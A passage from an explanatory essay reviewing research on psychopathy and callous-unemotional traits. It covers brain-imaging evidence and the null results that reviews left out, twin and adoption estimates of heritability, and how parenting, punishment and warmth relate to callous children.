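The total score also groups together very different people. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues point out in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (2024) that no single item is required for the diagnosis and none rules it out. About 14 million combinations of item scores reach the cut-off of 30. Only four items cover the affective traits (lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy and failure to accept responsibility), so a person could score zero on all four and still total 32.

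Such a man is probably rare. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, studied 178 prisoners who scored 30 or more. They averaged about 12 out of 16 on Factor 1. The four interpersonal items can supply at most 8 of those points, so the men must have averaged at least about 4 of the 8 affective points. But individual scores ranged from 8 to 16, so treating these men as one group may mix glib, grandiose men who have some feeling for others with men who have almost none.

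Larsen goes further in *Psychopathy Unmasked*, which, according to Bookshare's summary, holds that psychopathic offenders are neither meaningfully more dangerous than other offenders nor psychologically different from them. The mainstream view is close to the opposite, and *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, a 2025 imaging paper, calls psychopathy one of the strongest predictors of violence. But the checklist counts past offending, and past offenders often offend again, so a high score could predict violence even if callousness contributes little. Larsen's claim about psychological differences seems too strong. Radecki and colleagues found that prisoners who scored 30 or more reported less concern for unfortunate people than those who scored 20 or less, even after allowing for differences in perspective-taking. However, the prisoners rated their own concern, and some difference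 was to be expected because the checklist already counts lack of empathy.

The complaint about crimes matters less for children, because the usual questionnaire on CU traits has no questions about arrests. Many studies include only children with conduct problems, but researchers can still compare those with high and low CU traits, as they did in the laughter study.

### Null results that vanish from the reviews

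A null result means a test found no statistically significant difference. Few people read every brain-scan study, so most rely on review articles to learn how often researchers got null results.

Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, checked whether the reviews reported this accurately. In 38 studies of brain structure in adults assessed with the PCL-R or its screening version, 507 of 791 results (64%) were null. But of the 1,001 results that 45 review publications reported from this field, only 90 (9%) were null. Larsen adds in *Nautilus* that 19 of the 45 mentioned no null results.

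The reviewers might have had a good reason, such as leaving out parts of the brain that nobody expected to matter. Jalava and colleagues tested this by looking at the amygdala, which matters a great deal to the main theories. The original studies contained 13 amygdala results:

- six null results
- four reductions in volume
- one enlargement
- one difference in shape
- one relationship with psychopathy scores that did not follow a straight line

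Only three of the reviews' 116 mentions of amygdala findings were of null results. The reviews had evidently repeated the same few positive findings.

The count has two problems. Jalava and colleagues recorded a null result when a paper named a brain region in its introduction but gave no result for it, which is reasonable but still a guess. One study also supplied 312 of the 791 results, although leaving it out raises the share of null results slightly, to 68%. Neither problem comes close to explaining a drop from 64% to 9%.

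The reason this happened is harder to establish. Reviewers may have looked for what they expected to find, or followed the habits of earlier reviews, and journals may prefer a clear story. Larsen suspects that some of it is "spin" but concedes that honest oversight could produce the same pattern. In either case, a judge or psychologist who relied on the reviews would have been misled. All 15 reviews that made recommendations for the courts concluded that psychopathy has a basis in the brain. The one review that reported the null results fully was among the least cited.

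### The amygdala and the frontal cortex

Those figures concern the brain's structure, whereas most of the theories are about its activity. In 2022, Philip Deming, Mickela Heilicher and Koenigs reviewed amygdala studies of both kinds. Deming and colleagues later put the share of null results at 76.5% or more. Larsen quotes a figure of 70% for amygdala structure from a 2022 study. The two figures differ slightly, but both mean that most tests had null results.

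The 2024 review by Deming and colleagues covered the medial frontal cortex, the inner surface of the frontal lobes where the two halves of the brain face each other. This area includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the frontal region in Blair's model. The reviewers registered their plan in advance and found 101 studies of adults, which reported 1,573 relevant tests. The results of 85.4% of these tests were null.

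The significant results also conflicted. Higher total psychopathy scores went with less activity in the ventromedial region in 15 tests and more activity in 7, while 200 tests found no significant difference. In the dorsomedial region, just above it, 16 tests found less activity, 21 found more and 176 found no significant difference. The reported locations were unreliable too. Researchers had placed 14 points of reduced activity in the ventromedial region, but when Deming and colleagues plotted them on a standard brain map, only four fell mostly inside it.

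Tasks in which people had to work out or share someone's feelings were a partial exception. Three of the eight studies that tested total psychopathy scores in such tasks found reduced ventromedial activity, compared with about one in eight across all tasks. If the other views are right, a difference should be most likely in these tasks. But some of these studies came from a single research group and probably shared participants, and in the dorsomedial region increases were more common than reductions.

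Koenigs's involvement makes this 2024 review more persuasive because it undercut a conclusion he and Deming had published earlier. Their 2020 meta-analysis reported reliable brain correlates of psychopathy, including in this part of the brain. Jalava, Griffiths and Larsen had already doubted the imaging evidence.

### How small studies produce a record like this

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose psychopathic prisoners differ from others by 0.39 standard deviations on some brain measure. This is the largest difference in overall brain structure that Radecki and colleagues found, and its size is fairly typical of psychology. The table shows how often studies of various sizes would detect it if they split participants evenly into two groups and used the usual 5% significance threshold. The first three sample sizes are averages from the studies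 of ventromedial activity that Deming and colleagues reviewed.

| Participants | Studies with this average size | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Smallest third | 14% |
| 63 | All | 33% |
| 123 | Largest third | 57% |
| 210 | None (size needed for 80% power) | 80% |

So one would expect a long list of null results even if the difference were real. This weakens the critics' case as well as their opponents', since a null result from 22 people is very weak evidence about whether a difference exists.

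Small studies also exaggerate the size of effects. With 22 participants, a difference must reach about 0.89 standard deviations to be significant, more than twice its true size in this example. Studies that find a significant difference therefore report a large one, and later studies don't find effects as large. Several of the amygdala findings described earlier came from groups of 10 to 16.

Choosing which brain regions to examine further skews the evidence. A scan covers many thousands of points, so a researcher who tests them all must set a very strict statistical threshold to limit false positives. Testing only the amygdala allows a looser threshold, which makes differences there easier to find than differences elsewhere, and those differences then support the theory that led researchers to look there. Researchers can also vary the task, the comparison or the exact boundary of the region.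 If no real difference existed, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would still have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result.

Small samples alone, however, can't explain why studies found 16 reductions and 21 increases in the same region. In the example with 22 participants, only about 2% of the significant results would point the wrong way. Either many of these results are false positives, or psychopathy goes with more activity in some tasks and less in others. The largest studies were somewhat more likely to find differences, which suggests that there may be a real difference, but they too found increases about as often as reductions.

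### Pooling the scans

A meta-analysis should help because it combines many small samples. In brain imaging, the usual method is to collect the coordinates of every significant point and see whether they cluster. This method misses studies that found nothing, because they have no coordinates to contribute.

A 2018 meta-analysis linked psychopathy to less activity in the right amygdala. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, used a different method on 25 studies, found more activity there, and replicated none of the earlier findings. Their method required whole-brain studies, so they excluded 68 that had examined chosen regions, including much of the evidence for an underactive amygdala. Their result therefore shows how much the answer depends on which studies are counted, but it doesn't show that the amygdala is overactive.

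A more recent meta-analysis of 23 studies, with 534 psychopathic participants and nearly 600 others, found no place in the brain where the results reliably converged. When the researchers drew a small sphere around each reported point, no spot fell inside spheres from more than two studies.

The same researchers offer perhaps the best reply to the critics. Brain regions work in networks, so a fault in one network might show up at a different point in each study. For each study, they used scans of 1,000 healthy people to map the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at the points the study had reported. In some places, the maps from 20 of the 23 studies overlapped. The combined network also resembled one that other researchers had derived from 17 people who began behaving antisocially after brain injuries (the correlation was 0.50).

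This is promising, but it isn't yet enough to uphold the theories. Some regions are connected to much of the brain, so widely scattered points might be linked to them whatever the studies were about. The network's layout also matched the activity of genes linked to 98 disorders, including amnesia and depression, so the match isn't evidence of something peculiar to psychopathy. Neither the amygdala nor the ventromedial cortex was one of the network's main hubs. When the researchers analysed the interpersonal and affective traits separately, which include lack of concern for others, no network passed their strict statistical test. The connections were mapped in healthy people, so the next step is to see whether they differ in psychopathic people.

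### What the largest sample found

Radecki and colleagues analysed brain scans of 804 imprisoned men, which gave them far more statistical power than most earlier studies. They compared the 178 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with the 289 who scored 20 or less. The high scorers had a larger total surface area of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The difference was 0.39 standard deviations, the figure used above. It was significant in 65 of 360 regions and changed little after the researchers allowed for race and past drug use. The two groups did not differ in the thickness of the cortex.

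They also tested whether brain structure could predict psychopathic traits in men whose data they had set aside. Surface area accounted for about 8% of the variation in Factor 1 scores but did not predict Factor 2 scores. The link is too weak to predict any one man's score well, but results that hold in new people are rare in this field, and this one counts against Larsen's claim that no reliable link of any kind has emerged.

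The larger cortical surface that Radecki and colleagues found doesn't support the older theories. Researchers had mostly reported less brain tissue in psychopathy, and *Evil's Anatomy* cites a meta-analysis by De Brito and colleagues that found reduced volume in two frontal areas. Volume depends on area and thickness, so a larger surface of normal thickness should mean more tissue. Radecki and colleagues had expected reductions and acknowledge the conflict. They also found no link between cortical structure and what the men said about their own empathy. The difference in surface area may be real but have little to do with why these men don't care about others.

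### Children and evidence without scanners

All of the audits excluded children and teenagers. Adult prisoners have often had years of drug use, medication or head injuries, which Larsen suggests may explain some of the differences. A ten-year-old usually has a much shorter history of this kind, so scans of children could in principle give a clearer answer, but so far they haven't. *Psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits in adolescence* (Nelson Aguiar, Vitacco and colleagues, 2023) describes the imaging findings on psychopathic and CU traits as inconsistent too.

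A better defence is that much of the evidence does not depend on brain scans. Lykken's prisoners failed to avoid the shocks, and that result stands whatever scans show about the amygdala. Larsen also concedes in Nautilus that reviews of other topics, such as treatment and dangerousness, have generally been accurate, so the bias in the imaging reviews is no reason to dismiss the rest of the field. But behavioural studies can also be too small, as the typical study of psychopathy and theory of mind was.

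The best evidence for the low-fear theory still stands, because it comes from learning tasks, startled blinks and sweating palms. But the theory can no longer rely on the claim that an underactive amygdala reliably accompanies psychopathy. Birbaumer's well-known study of ten psychopathic men looks less decisive beside so many null results. These results are a bigger problem for Blair's theory, because the amygdala and the ventromedial cortex are part of its explanation. Its central idea, that other people's distress doesn't feel bad to callous people, could be true whichever brain regions are involved, but it now depends more heavily on face-recognition studies with conflicting results.

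The view that callous children find too little reward in closeness is the least weakened, because it rests mainly on ratings by parents and observers. Only details such as the weak insula response to laughter are in doubt. The experiments on startle and dot-counting still support Newman's theory, but Meffert's brain scans offer it even less support.

None of these scans could have shown that the traits are inborn. A difference in a 35-year-old prisoner's brain might have been there at birth, or it might be the result of how he has lived. Such a difference also can't prove that the diagnosis identifies a real condition. Jalava and colleagues criticise Kent Kiehl and Morris Hoffman for arguing that brain findings should end doubts about Hare's checklist. They object that many different conditions can go with a difference in the same brain region. Researchers have to study twins and adopted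 children to find out how far callousness is inherited.

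## Whether the traits arise despite ordinary upbringing

Observing ordinary families can't show whether a callous child was born that way, even when the parents are affectionate and their other two children are considerate, because most parents give their children both their genes and their home. Researchers have therefore studied identical and fraternal twins, who differ in how many genes they share, and adopted children, who get their genes and their upbringing from different people.

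### How twin studies estimate heritability

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in one population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins. Twins of both kinds usually grow up in the same home, so if only the home mattered, fraternal twins would be as alike in callousness as identical twins.

Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, analysed mothers' ratings of 8,958 twin pairs in England and Wales. At age seven, the correlation between twins' callous-unemotional scores was 0.65 in identical pairs and 0.35 in fraternal pairs. Fraternal twins are half as genetically similar as identical twins, so the gap of 0.30 represents half of the genetic influence. Doubling it gives a heritability of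 60%.

Genes then explain 0.60 of the 0.65 correlation between identical twins. The remaining 0.05 represents the shared environment, which is anything apart from genes that makes siblings alike. If only genes and the shared environment mattered, the correlation would be 1. The missing 0.35 therefore represents the non-shared environment, which is anything apart from genes that makes siblings differ, such as having different friends or chance, along with measurement error.

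The table gives the correlations at four ages, with estimates from a fuller statistical model that differ slightly from the hand calculation.

| Age | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Genes | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 65.5% | 1.5% | 33.0% |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 49.1% | 31.4% | 19.5% |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 55.5% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
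| 16 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 58.3% | 24.5% | 17.2% |

The twin method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar experiences than fraternal twins in ways that affect callousness. If they do, the heritability estimates are too high.

After age seven, the shared environment accounted for a fifth to nearly a third of the differences in CU traits, but its influence rarely lasted. Takahashi and colleagues used all four ages to estimate each child's baseline level of CU traits and how fast it rose or fell. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in baseline level and 43.6% of the differences in rate of change, and the shared environment did not reliably contribute to either. The baseline figure is higher than any in the table partly because combining several ages removes some measurement error. Some of the short-lived shared influence may come from the mothers' ratings. Each mother rated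 both twins, so a generous or irritable mood that day would have made them look more alike.

The genes that affected changes in callousness were almost entirely different from those that affected its baseline level. A child may therefore become more or less callous because of genes that had no effect on the trait when he was small.

### Children with very high scores

Marked callousness may have different causes from differences across the whole population, so some twin studies start with the highest scorers and measure how far their twins also score above the population average. Humayun and colleagues did this with 627 seven-year-olds whom teachers had rated in roughly the top tenth for CU traits but not for anxiety. The identical twins of these children scored 73% as far above average as the children themselves, and the fraternal twins 35% as far. Doubling the difference between these percentages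 suggests that genes account for about 76% of the gap between high scorers and the average child.

An earlier analysis by Essi Viding and her colleagues in 2005 put this figure at 67%, according to *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* (Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues, 2016). It was 81% for children who also had high levels of antisocial behaviour, but only 30% for antisocial behaviour without high CU traits. This contrast is the main reason for thinking that callous children have a more strongly inherited kind of conduct problem. But the margins of error were very wide (50 to 112% for the 81% estimate and −10 to 70% for the 30% estimate), and the estimates were closer, at 75% and 53%, when the researchers repeated the comparison at age nine. All of these figures come from the same British project as Takahashi's, the Twins Early Development Study, so they don't confirm one another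 as separate samples would.

Humayun's figures also help explain the considerate siblings. The high scorers with fraternal twins averaged 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, but their twins averaged only 0.7. If those twins' scores followed a bell curve, about 70% would have fallen below the cut-off for high CU traits. Siblings of different ages share as many genes as fraternal twins do, so most siblings of a callous child should not be unusually callous, even if the trait is strongly inherited. About 45% of high scorers' identical twins would also have fallen below the cut-off, though measurement error probably accounts for some of them.

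### Why the estimates vary

Reviews of twin studies give heritabilities between 36% and 78% for CU traits, though some results fall outside that range. Tuvblad and colleagues found one of the lowest estimates. They asked preschool teachers in Sweden to rate 1,189 five-year-old twins on a questionnaire designed for young children. Genes accounted for 25% of the differences in CU traits and the shared environment for 48%. Fraternal twins were almost as alike as identical twins. Among boys, the correlation was 0.66 for fraternal twins and 0.72 for identical twins.

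If one teacher rated both twins, that teacher's general leniency could have made them look alike. But it should also have affected the ratings of impulsiveness, and the shared environment accounted for only 9% of the differences in those. Teachers' ratings also don't always produce low heritability estimates. Takahashi and colleagues cite a study of 622 pairs aged seven to 12 in which teachers' ratings gave a heritability of 89% for the baseline level. The home may matter more at five, or the Swedish questionnaire may measure something slightly different.

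Newer work on preschoolers doesn't settle this. Hung, Ganiban and Saudino (2025), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Development of Callous-Unemotional Behaviors*, followed 310 pairs from age three to five. Genes mostly explained why some children stayed more callous than others, but changes in a child's own level were due mainly to the non-shared environment. Takahashi and colleagues, by contrast, found that genes mattered about as much as the non-shared environment for change between seven and 16. The two studies covered different ages and used different questionnaires, and 310 pairs is a small sample for this kind of analysis.

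Genes seem to matter a good deal, but the evidence is too imprecise to support a single figure such as "two-thirds genetic".

### What heritability does not show

Heritability describes differences within a population, so a figure of 65% does not mean that 65% of one boy's callousness comes from his genes. It also depends on how much people's circumstances vary. If every parent in a country became equally warm, warmth could no longer explain why some children are more callous than others, and heritability would rise. Yet each child might need that warmth as much as before. As Humayun and colleagues point out, their community sample probably included very few severely abusive homes, so estimates from such samples provide little evidence about the effects of abuse.

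A heritable trait can also change. Heritability concerns differences between people's scores, so it can't show what would lower everyone's score. The British twins' average score, as rated by their mothers, fell from 3.1 at age seven to 2.6 at 16 on a 14-point scale.

Parents can have a substantial effect even when the effect of shared environment is small, because they often treat their children differently, and two children may react differently to the same treatment. If a father's long absence upsets one twin and hardly bothers the other, its effect may count as non-shared environment even though both twins experienced it.

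### The search for genes

Researchers have not yet found genes that explain much of why these traits arise. Viding and Pingault (2016) wrote in an editorial, *Can Positive Parental Reinforcement Counter Genetic Risk for Callous-Unemotional Behavior?*, that the relevant genetic variants had not yet been reliably identified. They also wrote that genes code for proteins rather than directly for callous behaviour. These proteins may affect how the brain develops and responds, which may make callousness more likely. Researchers once hoped to show how particular genes interact with upbringing, but according to Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek (2025), in *Annual Research Review*, much of the best evidence still comes from twins and adopted children.

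Twin studies can detect genetic influence without identifying any genes, so this doesn't refute them. If hundreds of variants each have a tiny effect, a study needs a very large sample to find them. Takahashi and colleagues add that different genes seem to matter at different ages, so a search that mixes seven-year-olds with teenagers could miss both sets.

Researchers can also combine many genetic variants into one polygenic score. Hyde and colleagues describe a parenting programme that improved the course of conduct problems only in children whose polygenic scores put them at high risk. The study did not concern CU traits in particular, but it suggests that the children at greatest genetic risk may be the ones whom parents can help most.

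### Children whose parents did not give them their genes

The Early Growth and Development Study follows 561 American children, most of whom went to their adoptive families within a few days of birth. If such a child resembles his biological mother, her parenting can't be the reason.

In 2016, Luke Hyde and his colleagues used this study to look for inherited risk. According to Viding and Pingault, children whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour showed more callous behaviour at 27 months, as rated by their adoptive mothers (standardised coefficient 0.16). This history did not predict defiance or attention problems, so the risk seems to have been fairly specific to callous behaviour.

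The researchers also filmed adoptive mothers and their 18-month-old children during a three-minute tidying task and counted how often the mothers praised them with phrases like "good job". Children who got more praise were less callous at 27 months (−0.19). Among children whose adoptive mothers praised them a lot, the link between callousness and the biological mother's antisocial behaviour practically disappeared (0.01).

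This finding may also help reconcile the adoption and twin results. If warm parenting protects mainly children at genetic risk, an ordinary twin analysis will count much of that protection as genetic, because identical twins share both the risk and the parents. Heritability can therefore be high even if parents make a real difference to the children most at risk.

But both links were weak, each corresponding to only about 3 or 4% of the differences between children. Toddlers who help to tidy up also give their mothers more to praise, so the children's behaviour may partly explain the link with praise. That link remained after the researchers allowed for how callous the children had already seemed at 18 months, but the children may have differed in other ways. The biological mothers had also provided the environment in the womb, so some of the risk they passed on may not be genetic. Viding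 and Pingault caution that the benefit may not last, since environmental influences on conduct problems tend to be short-lived.

The adoptive families were also unusually well off and probably highly motivated. They therefore do not represent families in general, but they are a good test of whether callousness can arise without bad parenting. Inherited risk was still linked to callousness in these homes, mainly when mothers gave less praise during a tidying task. Giving little praise is far less serious than neglect, so some ordinary differences between homes may matter to a child at risk, even if his siblings would do well in any of them.

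### What the children might have inherited

In a companion study, *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous–unemotional behaviour*, Waller, Trentacosta and colleagues (2016) examined whether these children had inherited either of the two dispositions in the STAR model, low fear and low affiliation. They asked the biological mothers how fearful and how sociable they themselves were. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers showed them a scary toy dragon and rated how readily they approached it. The researchers also rated how affectionate the children were with their adoptive parents.

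Biological mothers who reported less fear had children who were bolder with the dragon, and bolder children were more callous at 27 months. This supports the low-fear theory better than the rural American study in the STAR section does, though the mother's fearlessness had only a very small effect on callousness through the child's boldness. When adoptive mothers gave a lot of praise, bold children were not reliably more callous than timid ones, which fits Kochanska's suggestion that a warm bond can build a conscience in fearless children. Adoptive fathers' praise made no detectable difference.

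The evidence on affiliation is less consistent. Biological mothers who described themselves as less warm and sociable had more callous children, and less affectionate toddlers became more callous. But the less sociable mothers did not have less affectionate toddlers, so the toddlers' affection did not explain the link between the mothers' sociability and the children's callousness. Waller and colleagues suggest that a few minutes of hugs and smiles may be too crude a measure of affection, or that the adoptive parents had already influenced how affectionate the children were. Praise had offset the risk from fearlessness, but it did not reliably offset the risk from low affiliation.

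### How children shape the parenting they get

Callous children often have harsher parents, but this alone doesn't show that harshness made them callous. Genes that make parents harsh may also make the children who inherit them callous. Geneticists call this passive gene–environment correlation, because the child has done nothing to bring it about. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* (Dotterer, Burt and colleagues, 2021) reports a pattern that would fit this explanation. Parents who reported more of the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy also reported harsher, less warm parenting and more callous teenagers. However, most of these links disappeared when different family members rated the parent and the child.

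Another possibility is evocative gene–environment correlation, in which a child's inherited behaviour changes how people treat him. Suppose a girl and her brother both break a neighbour's window. The girl cries and apologises, and her father soon comforts her. The boy shrugs, so his father shouts at him, and starts to smack him when shouting doesn't work. After a few years of this, an observer might easily conclude that the father's harshness had made the boy callous.

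Hyde and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which children's own genes accounted for over 40% of the variation in how harshly parents treated them. Adoption studies can help show how this happens, because adoptive parents don't share the child's genes. In one study, certain traits in the birth parents predicted how angry the child was at four and a half. Angrier children had more hostile adoptive parents at six and more behaviour problems at seven. In another, harsh parenting and callous behaviour each predicted the other between 27 and 54 months. So callous children probably provoke harsher treatment, which may then make them worse.

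Evoked parenting also complicates the twin estimates. Identical twins tend to provoke similar reactions from their parents because they behave alike. If those reactions make both twins more callous, the effect will count as genetic in a twin study, even though it depends on what the parents do. A parent who could stay calm with an unresponsive child might prevent that effect.

### Identical twins whose parents treat them differently

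Genes can't easily explain why one identical twin is more callous than the other. Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018) therefore studied 227 pairs of identical twins in *Parenting Is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression*. Parents rated statements about each twin, such as "I often lose my temper with my child" (quoted in the University of Michigan's *Antisocial behaviors in children linked to parenting*). On average, the twin who got harsher treatment was more aggressive and more callous, and the twin who got more warmth was less callous. Differences in warmth had no separate link with aggression.

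Hyde told the university that researchers can be more confident that parenting affects these traits because identical twins have the same DNA. The comparison does control for genes, but the study measured parenting and behaviour at the same time, so the parents may have been reacting to a difference that already existed, as Takahashi and colleagues note. Identical twins can also differ for many other reasons, including illness and chance. Mothers rated the twins' behaviour and supplied some of the ratings of parenting, so a mother who was annoyed with one twin might have described both her own parenting and the child's behaviour more negatively.

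Dotterer and colleagues partly dealt with this second problem by collecting reports from several family members on 109 pairs of identical twins, most of them teenagers. When a mother said she was harsher with one twin, the father tended to rate that twin as more callous (a correlation of 0.41). The twins' own ratings of callousness were not reliably linked to their mothers' reports of harshness. Parents may agree because they see the same thing, or because they have talked each other into the same view of a difficult child.

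Only a study that follows the twins over time can show which came first. Viding and her colleagues did this in 2009 and found that, within identical pairs, the twin whose parents disciplined them more harshly at seven was also more callous at that age. But harsher discipline at seven did not predict higher CU traits at 12 once the researchers allowed for the earlier difference in those traits. This is a serious problem for the view that harsh discipline makes schoolchildren callous, though the study did not cover earlier years or parental warmth.

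### Harshness and warmth

A much larger study, *Reciprocal Effects Between Negative Parenting and Children's Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Pezzoli et al., 2024), had similar results. It used data on 9,260 twin pairs between ages seven and 12 to test whether negative parenting predicted later CU traits and whether CU traits predicted later negative parenting. Negative parenting had only a small effect, most of which reflected genes and the shared environment. Children's CU traits also had little effect on later parenting. This seems to conflict with the evidence on evoked parenting, but many families' habits may already be established by age seven.

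An editorial published in response, *The Influence of Parenting on Callous-Unemotional Traits*, accepts these results but argues that they depend on which kind of parenting researchers measure. Pezzoli and colleagues asked about smacking, shouting, and feeling frustrated or angry with the child, but did not measure warmth, which may matter more for callous children. The editorial cites a study in which harsh, inconsistent parenting was linked to conduct problems only in children with low CU traits, while a lack of warmth was more strongly linked to conduct problems in children with high CU traits.

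Some twin evidence supports this distinction. Hyde and colleagues describe a study by Rachel Tomlinson and others in which the link between harshness and CU traits was almost entirely genetic, while about half of the link with warmth was environmental. But in *Genetic versus environmental influences on callous–unemotional traits in preadolescence* (2022), Perlstein, Hawes and colleagues asked children in 772 twin pairs how accepting their parents were. They found no genetic or environmental influences that acceptance and CU traits had in common, but the non-shared environment had more influence on CU traits when children felt less accepted. Acceptance might therefore protect children from other bad experiences without much direct effect on callousness.

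The editorial also reports a finding that complicates its argument. Its author's team followed adolescent boys for five years after an arrest. The parents of more callous boys became less warm, but boys with warmer parents did not become less callous. Callousness may therefore partly cause the lack of warmth, and by adolescence it may be too late for extra warmth to help.

Together, these studies provide little evidence that ordinary differences in parental harshness are a main cause of callousness after age seven. The evidence for an effect of parental warmth is stronger, especially in the first few years of life, but the effect looks modest.

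### Whether anxious children are the exception

According to the theory of primary and secondary variants, callous children who are calm (the primary variant) inherit the trait, while those who are anxious (the secondary variant) often acquire it through abuse or other trauma. If that is right, only the primary variant arises despite ordinary upbringing.

Maltreatment is a plausible cause of these traits. Humayun and colleagues review studies in which highly anxious offenders with psychopathic traits had suffered more abuse and trauma than less anxious offenders with similar traits. However, people in custody often have violent histories of many kinds. Abusive parents may also pass on genes that raise the risk of antisocial behaviour, so these comparisons can't show how much of the harm the abuse itself causes. Todorov and colleagues found similar levels of maltreatment in the high-anxiety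 and low-anxiety variants.

The twin results on anxiety fit the theory better, though imperfectly. Tomlinson and Pezzoli, in *Understanding the nature and nurture of callous-unemotional traits*, suggest that individual experiences of trauma might explain why the non-shared environment mattered more as anxiety rose, but they did not measure trauma. If parents abuse both twins, the abuse should tend to make the twins alike and so count as shared environment. The result fits better with bullying, with abuse of only one child, or with twins who react differently to the same events. Mothers rated both anxiety and callousness, and if their ratings were less reliable for anxious children, the extra error would also appear as non-shared environment.

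Humayun and colleagues found less difference between the variants. Group heritability was 75% for calm children with high CU traits and 66% for anxious ones, although the plausible range for the second figure was 33% to 95%. At age four, parents of the calm children reported about 0.4 standard deviations more smacking and shouting than other parents, while parents of the anxious children did not report more. The anxious group was small and the questions about discipline were unreliable, but the pattern is not what the theory predicts. Humayun and colleagues suggest that some children may inherit separate tendencies to callousness and anxiety, or become anxious because their behaviour gets them into trouble.

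Mothers' warmth doesn't clearly distinguish the anxious and calm variants either. *Dimensions of Warm Parenting Attributions Differentiate Conduct Problem Subtypes in Young Children* compared 59 children who had conduct problems alone with 38 anxious callous children and 38 calm callous children. Mothers of the anxious callous children expressed less warmth than mothers of children with conduct problems alone, but not reliably less than mothers of the calm callous children. Mothers of the calm callous children were less likely than mothers of children with conduct problems alone to see good intentions in what their children did. Seeing their children this way could be a cause of the callousness or an accurate perception of it.

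Calm children with callous-unemotional traits are therefore probably more likely than anxious ones to have had an ordinary upbringing, but anxiety is a poor test of whether a particular child did. A calm child may have suffered years of abuse, and an anxious one may have affectionate parents. Tomlinson and Pezzoli advise clinicians to consider past trauma when a callous child is anxious. The similar rates of maltreatment that Todorov and colleagues found are a good reason to ask calm children about it too.

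## Whether punishment fails and warmth works

Twin studies provide little evidence that ordinary harshness makes schoolchildren callous, but they can't show what would help a child who is already callous. Several treatment programmes are based on the idea that such children learn little from punishment but respond well to warmth and rewards. This idea came from research on families in the 1990s, and clinical trials have since tested parts of it.

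### Parenting and conduct problems

Wootton, Frick and colleagues (1997), in *Ineffective Parenting and Childhood Conduct Problems*, studied 136 children referred to clinics and 30 volunteers, all aged 6 to 13. Ineffective parenting was linked to conduct problems only in children without marked CU traits. Children with those traits apparently behaved about as badly whether their parents were effective or not.

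Findings like this don't show that parent training would be less effective for callous children, although some people took them that way, according to *Using machine learning to identify parenting features prospectively related to callous-unemotional traits*. *Parent-Child Interaction Therapy Adapted for Preschoolers with Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Kimonis, Fleming and colleagues, 2019) describes the parenting in question as coercive and inconsistent, so the lack of a link between that parenting and the children's behaviour is little evidence about warmth. A child's behaviour might also improve when his parents try something new, even if it is unrelated to how they already treat him.

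Later research has not clearly replicated the 1997 result. Facci, Baroncelli and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Parenting and Children's Conduct Problems*, surveyed fewer than 170 Italian mothers of children aged three to five. They found no reliable sign that the link between parenting and conduct problems depended on CU traits. But they tested this indirectly, by checking whether the combination of CU traits and conduct problems predicted parenting, and the sample was small enough that they could have missed a real difference.

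Their other results partly support a different version of the claim, that harshness matters for conduct problems and warmth for callousness. After adjustment for conduct problems, mothers of children with higher CU traits were less involved and used less praise and reward (standardised coefficient −0.31), and felt less warmth towards the child (−0.22), but did not punish more harshly. Harsh punishment was associated with conduct problems (0.24). The support is only partial because inconsistent discipline was associated with CU traits (0.21), and mothers also felt less warmth towards children with more conduct problems (−0.18).

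*Psychopathy and Pride* cites two studies, one of girls aged seven and eight and one of boys aged four to 12, that link warmth to better behaviour in callous children specifically. Here too, though, the children's behaviour may have affected how warmly they were treated.

### What builds a conscience in a fearless child

Grazyna Kochanska's studies are the main reason to expect warmth to help. She followed ordinary toddlers, not callous ones, and found that the kind of parenting linked to a stronger conscience depended on the child's temperament. In fearful toddlers, a stronger conscience was linked to gentle discipline, which relies on calm requests and explanations rather than threats. Gentle discipline made little difference for fearless toddlers, whose conscience was stronger when they had a warm, responsive bond with their mother. *Psychopathy and Pride* adds that fearless children did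 not tend to respond constructively to coercive discipline either.

Suppose a timid girl snatches a toy and her mother quietly tells her to give it back. The girl feels uneasy enough to remember what her mother said, but not so frightened that she can think of nothing else. Her fearless brother feels little when he hears the same words, and shouting may only make him angry. But if he enjoys his mother's company, he has a reason to do what she wants, and in time he may come to want it himself.

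This explanation relies on the brother enjoying his mother's company. Callous children may be both fearless and cold, as the STAR model holds, in which case a parent's warmth would influence them less. The adoption study's results on praise gave some sign of this. Kochanska's findings therefore offer more hope for a fearless child who likes people than for one who doesn't.

### Whether time-out works

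Parent training is the usual treatment for conduct problems in young children. Parents learn to reward good behaviour with praise and attention, and to respond to bad behaviour with time-out, a few minutes spent somewhere dull. In 2005, David Hawes and Mark Dadds compared how parents of young boys rated these two parts of a programme. Kimonis and colleagues report that parents of boys with high CU traits found time-out less effective than other parents did, but both groups thought rewards worked.

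Many later treatments drew on this result, but it rests on parents' impressions. A parent who sees no tears may decide that time-out has failed when the child has learned from it. Kimonis, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Affective and Behavioral Responses to Time-Out in Preschool Children With Conduct Problems*, therefore observed 87 children, aged about five on average, while their parents used time-out. Children with high CU traits were less upset when first put in time-out, as the low-fear theory predicts. But they behaved no worse there than children with conduct problems alone, and did not stay longer. After at least three weeks of this discipline, most of the 87 obeyed their parents well enough in a treatment session to avoid time-out for disobedience. If this was equally true of the high-CU children, a consequence can teach a child to comply without upsetting him much.

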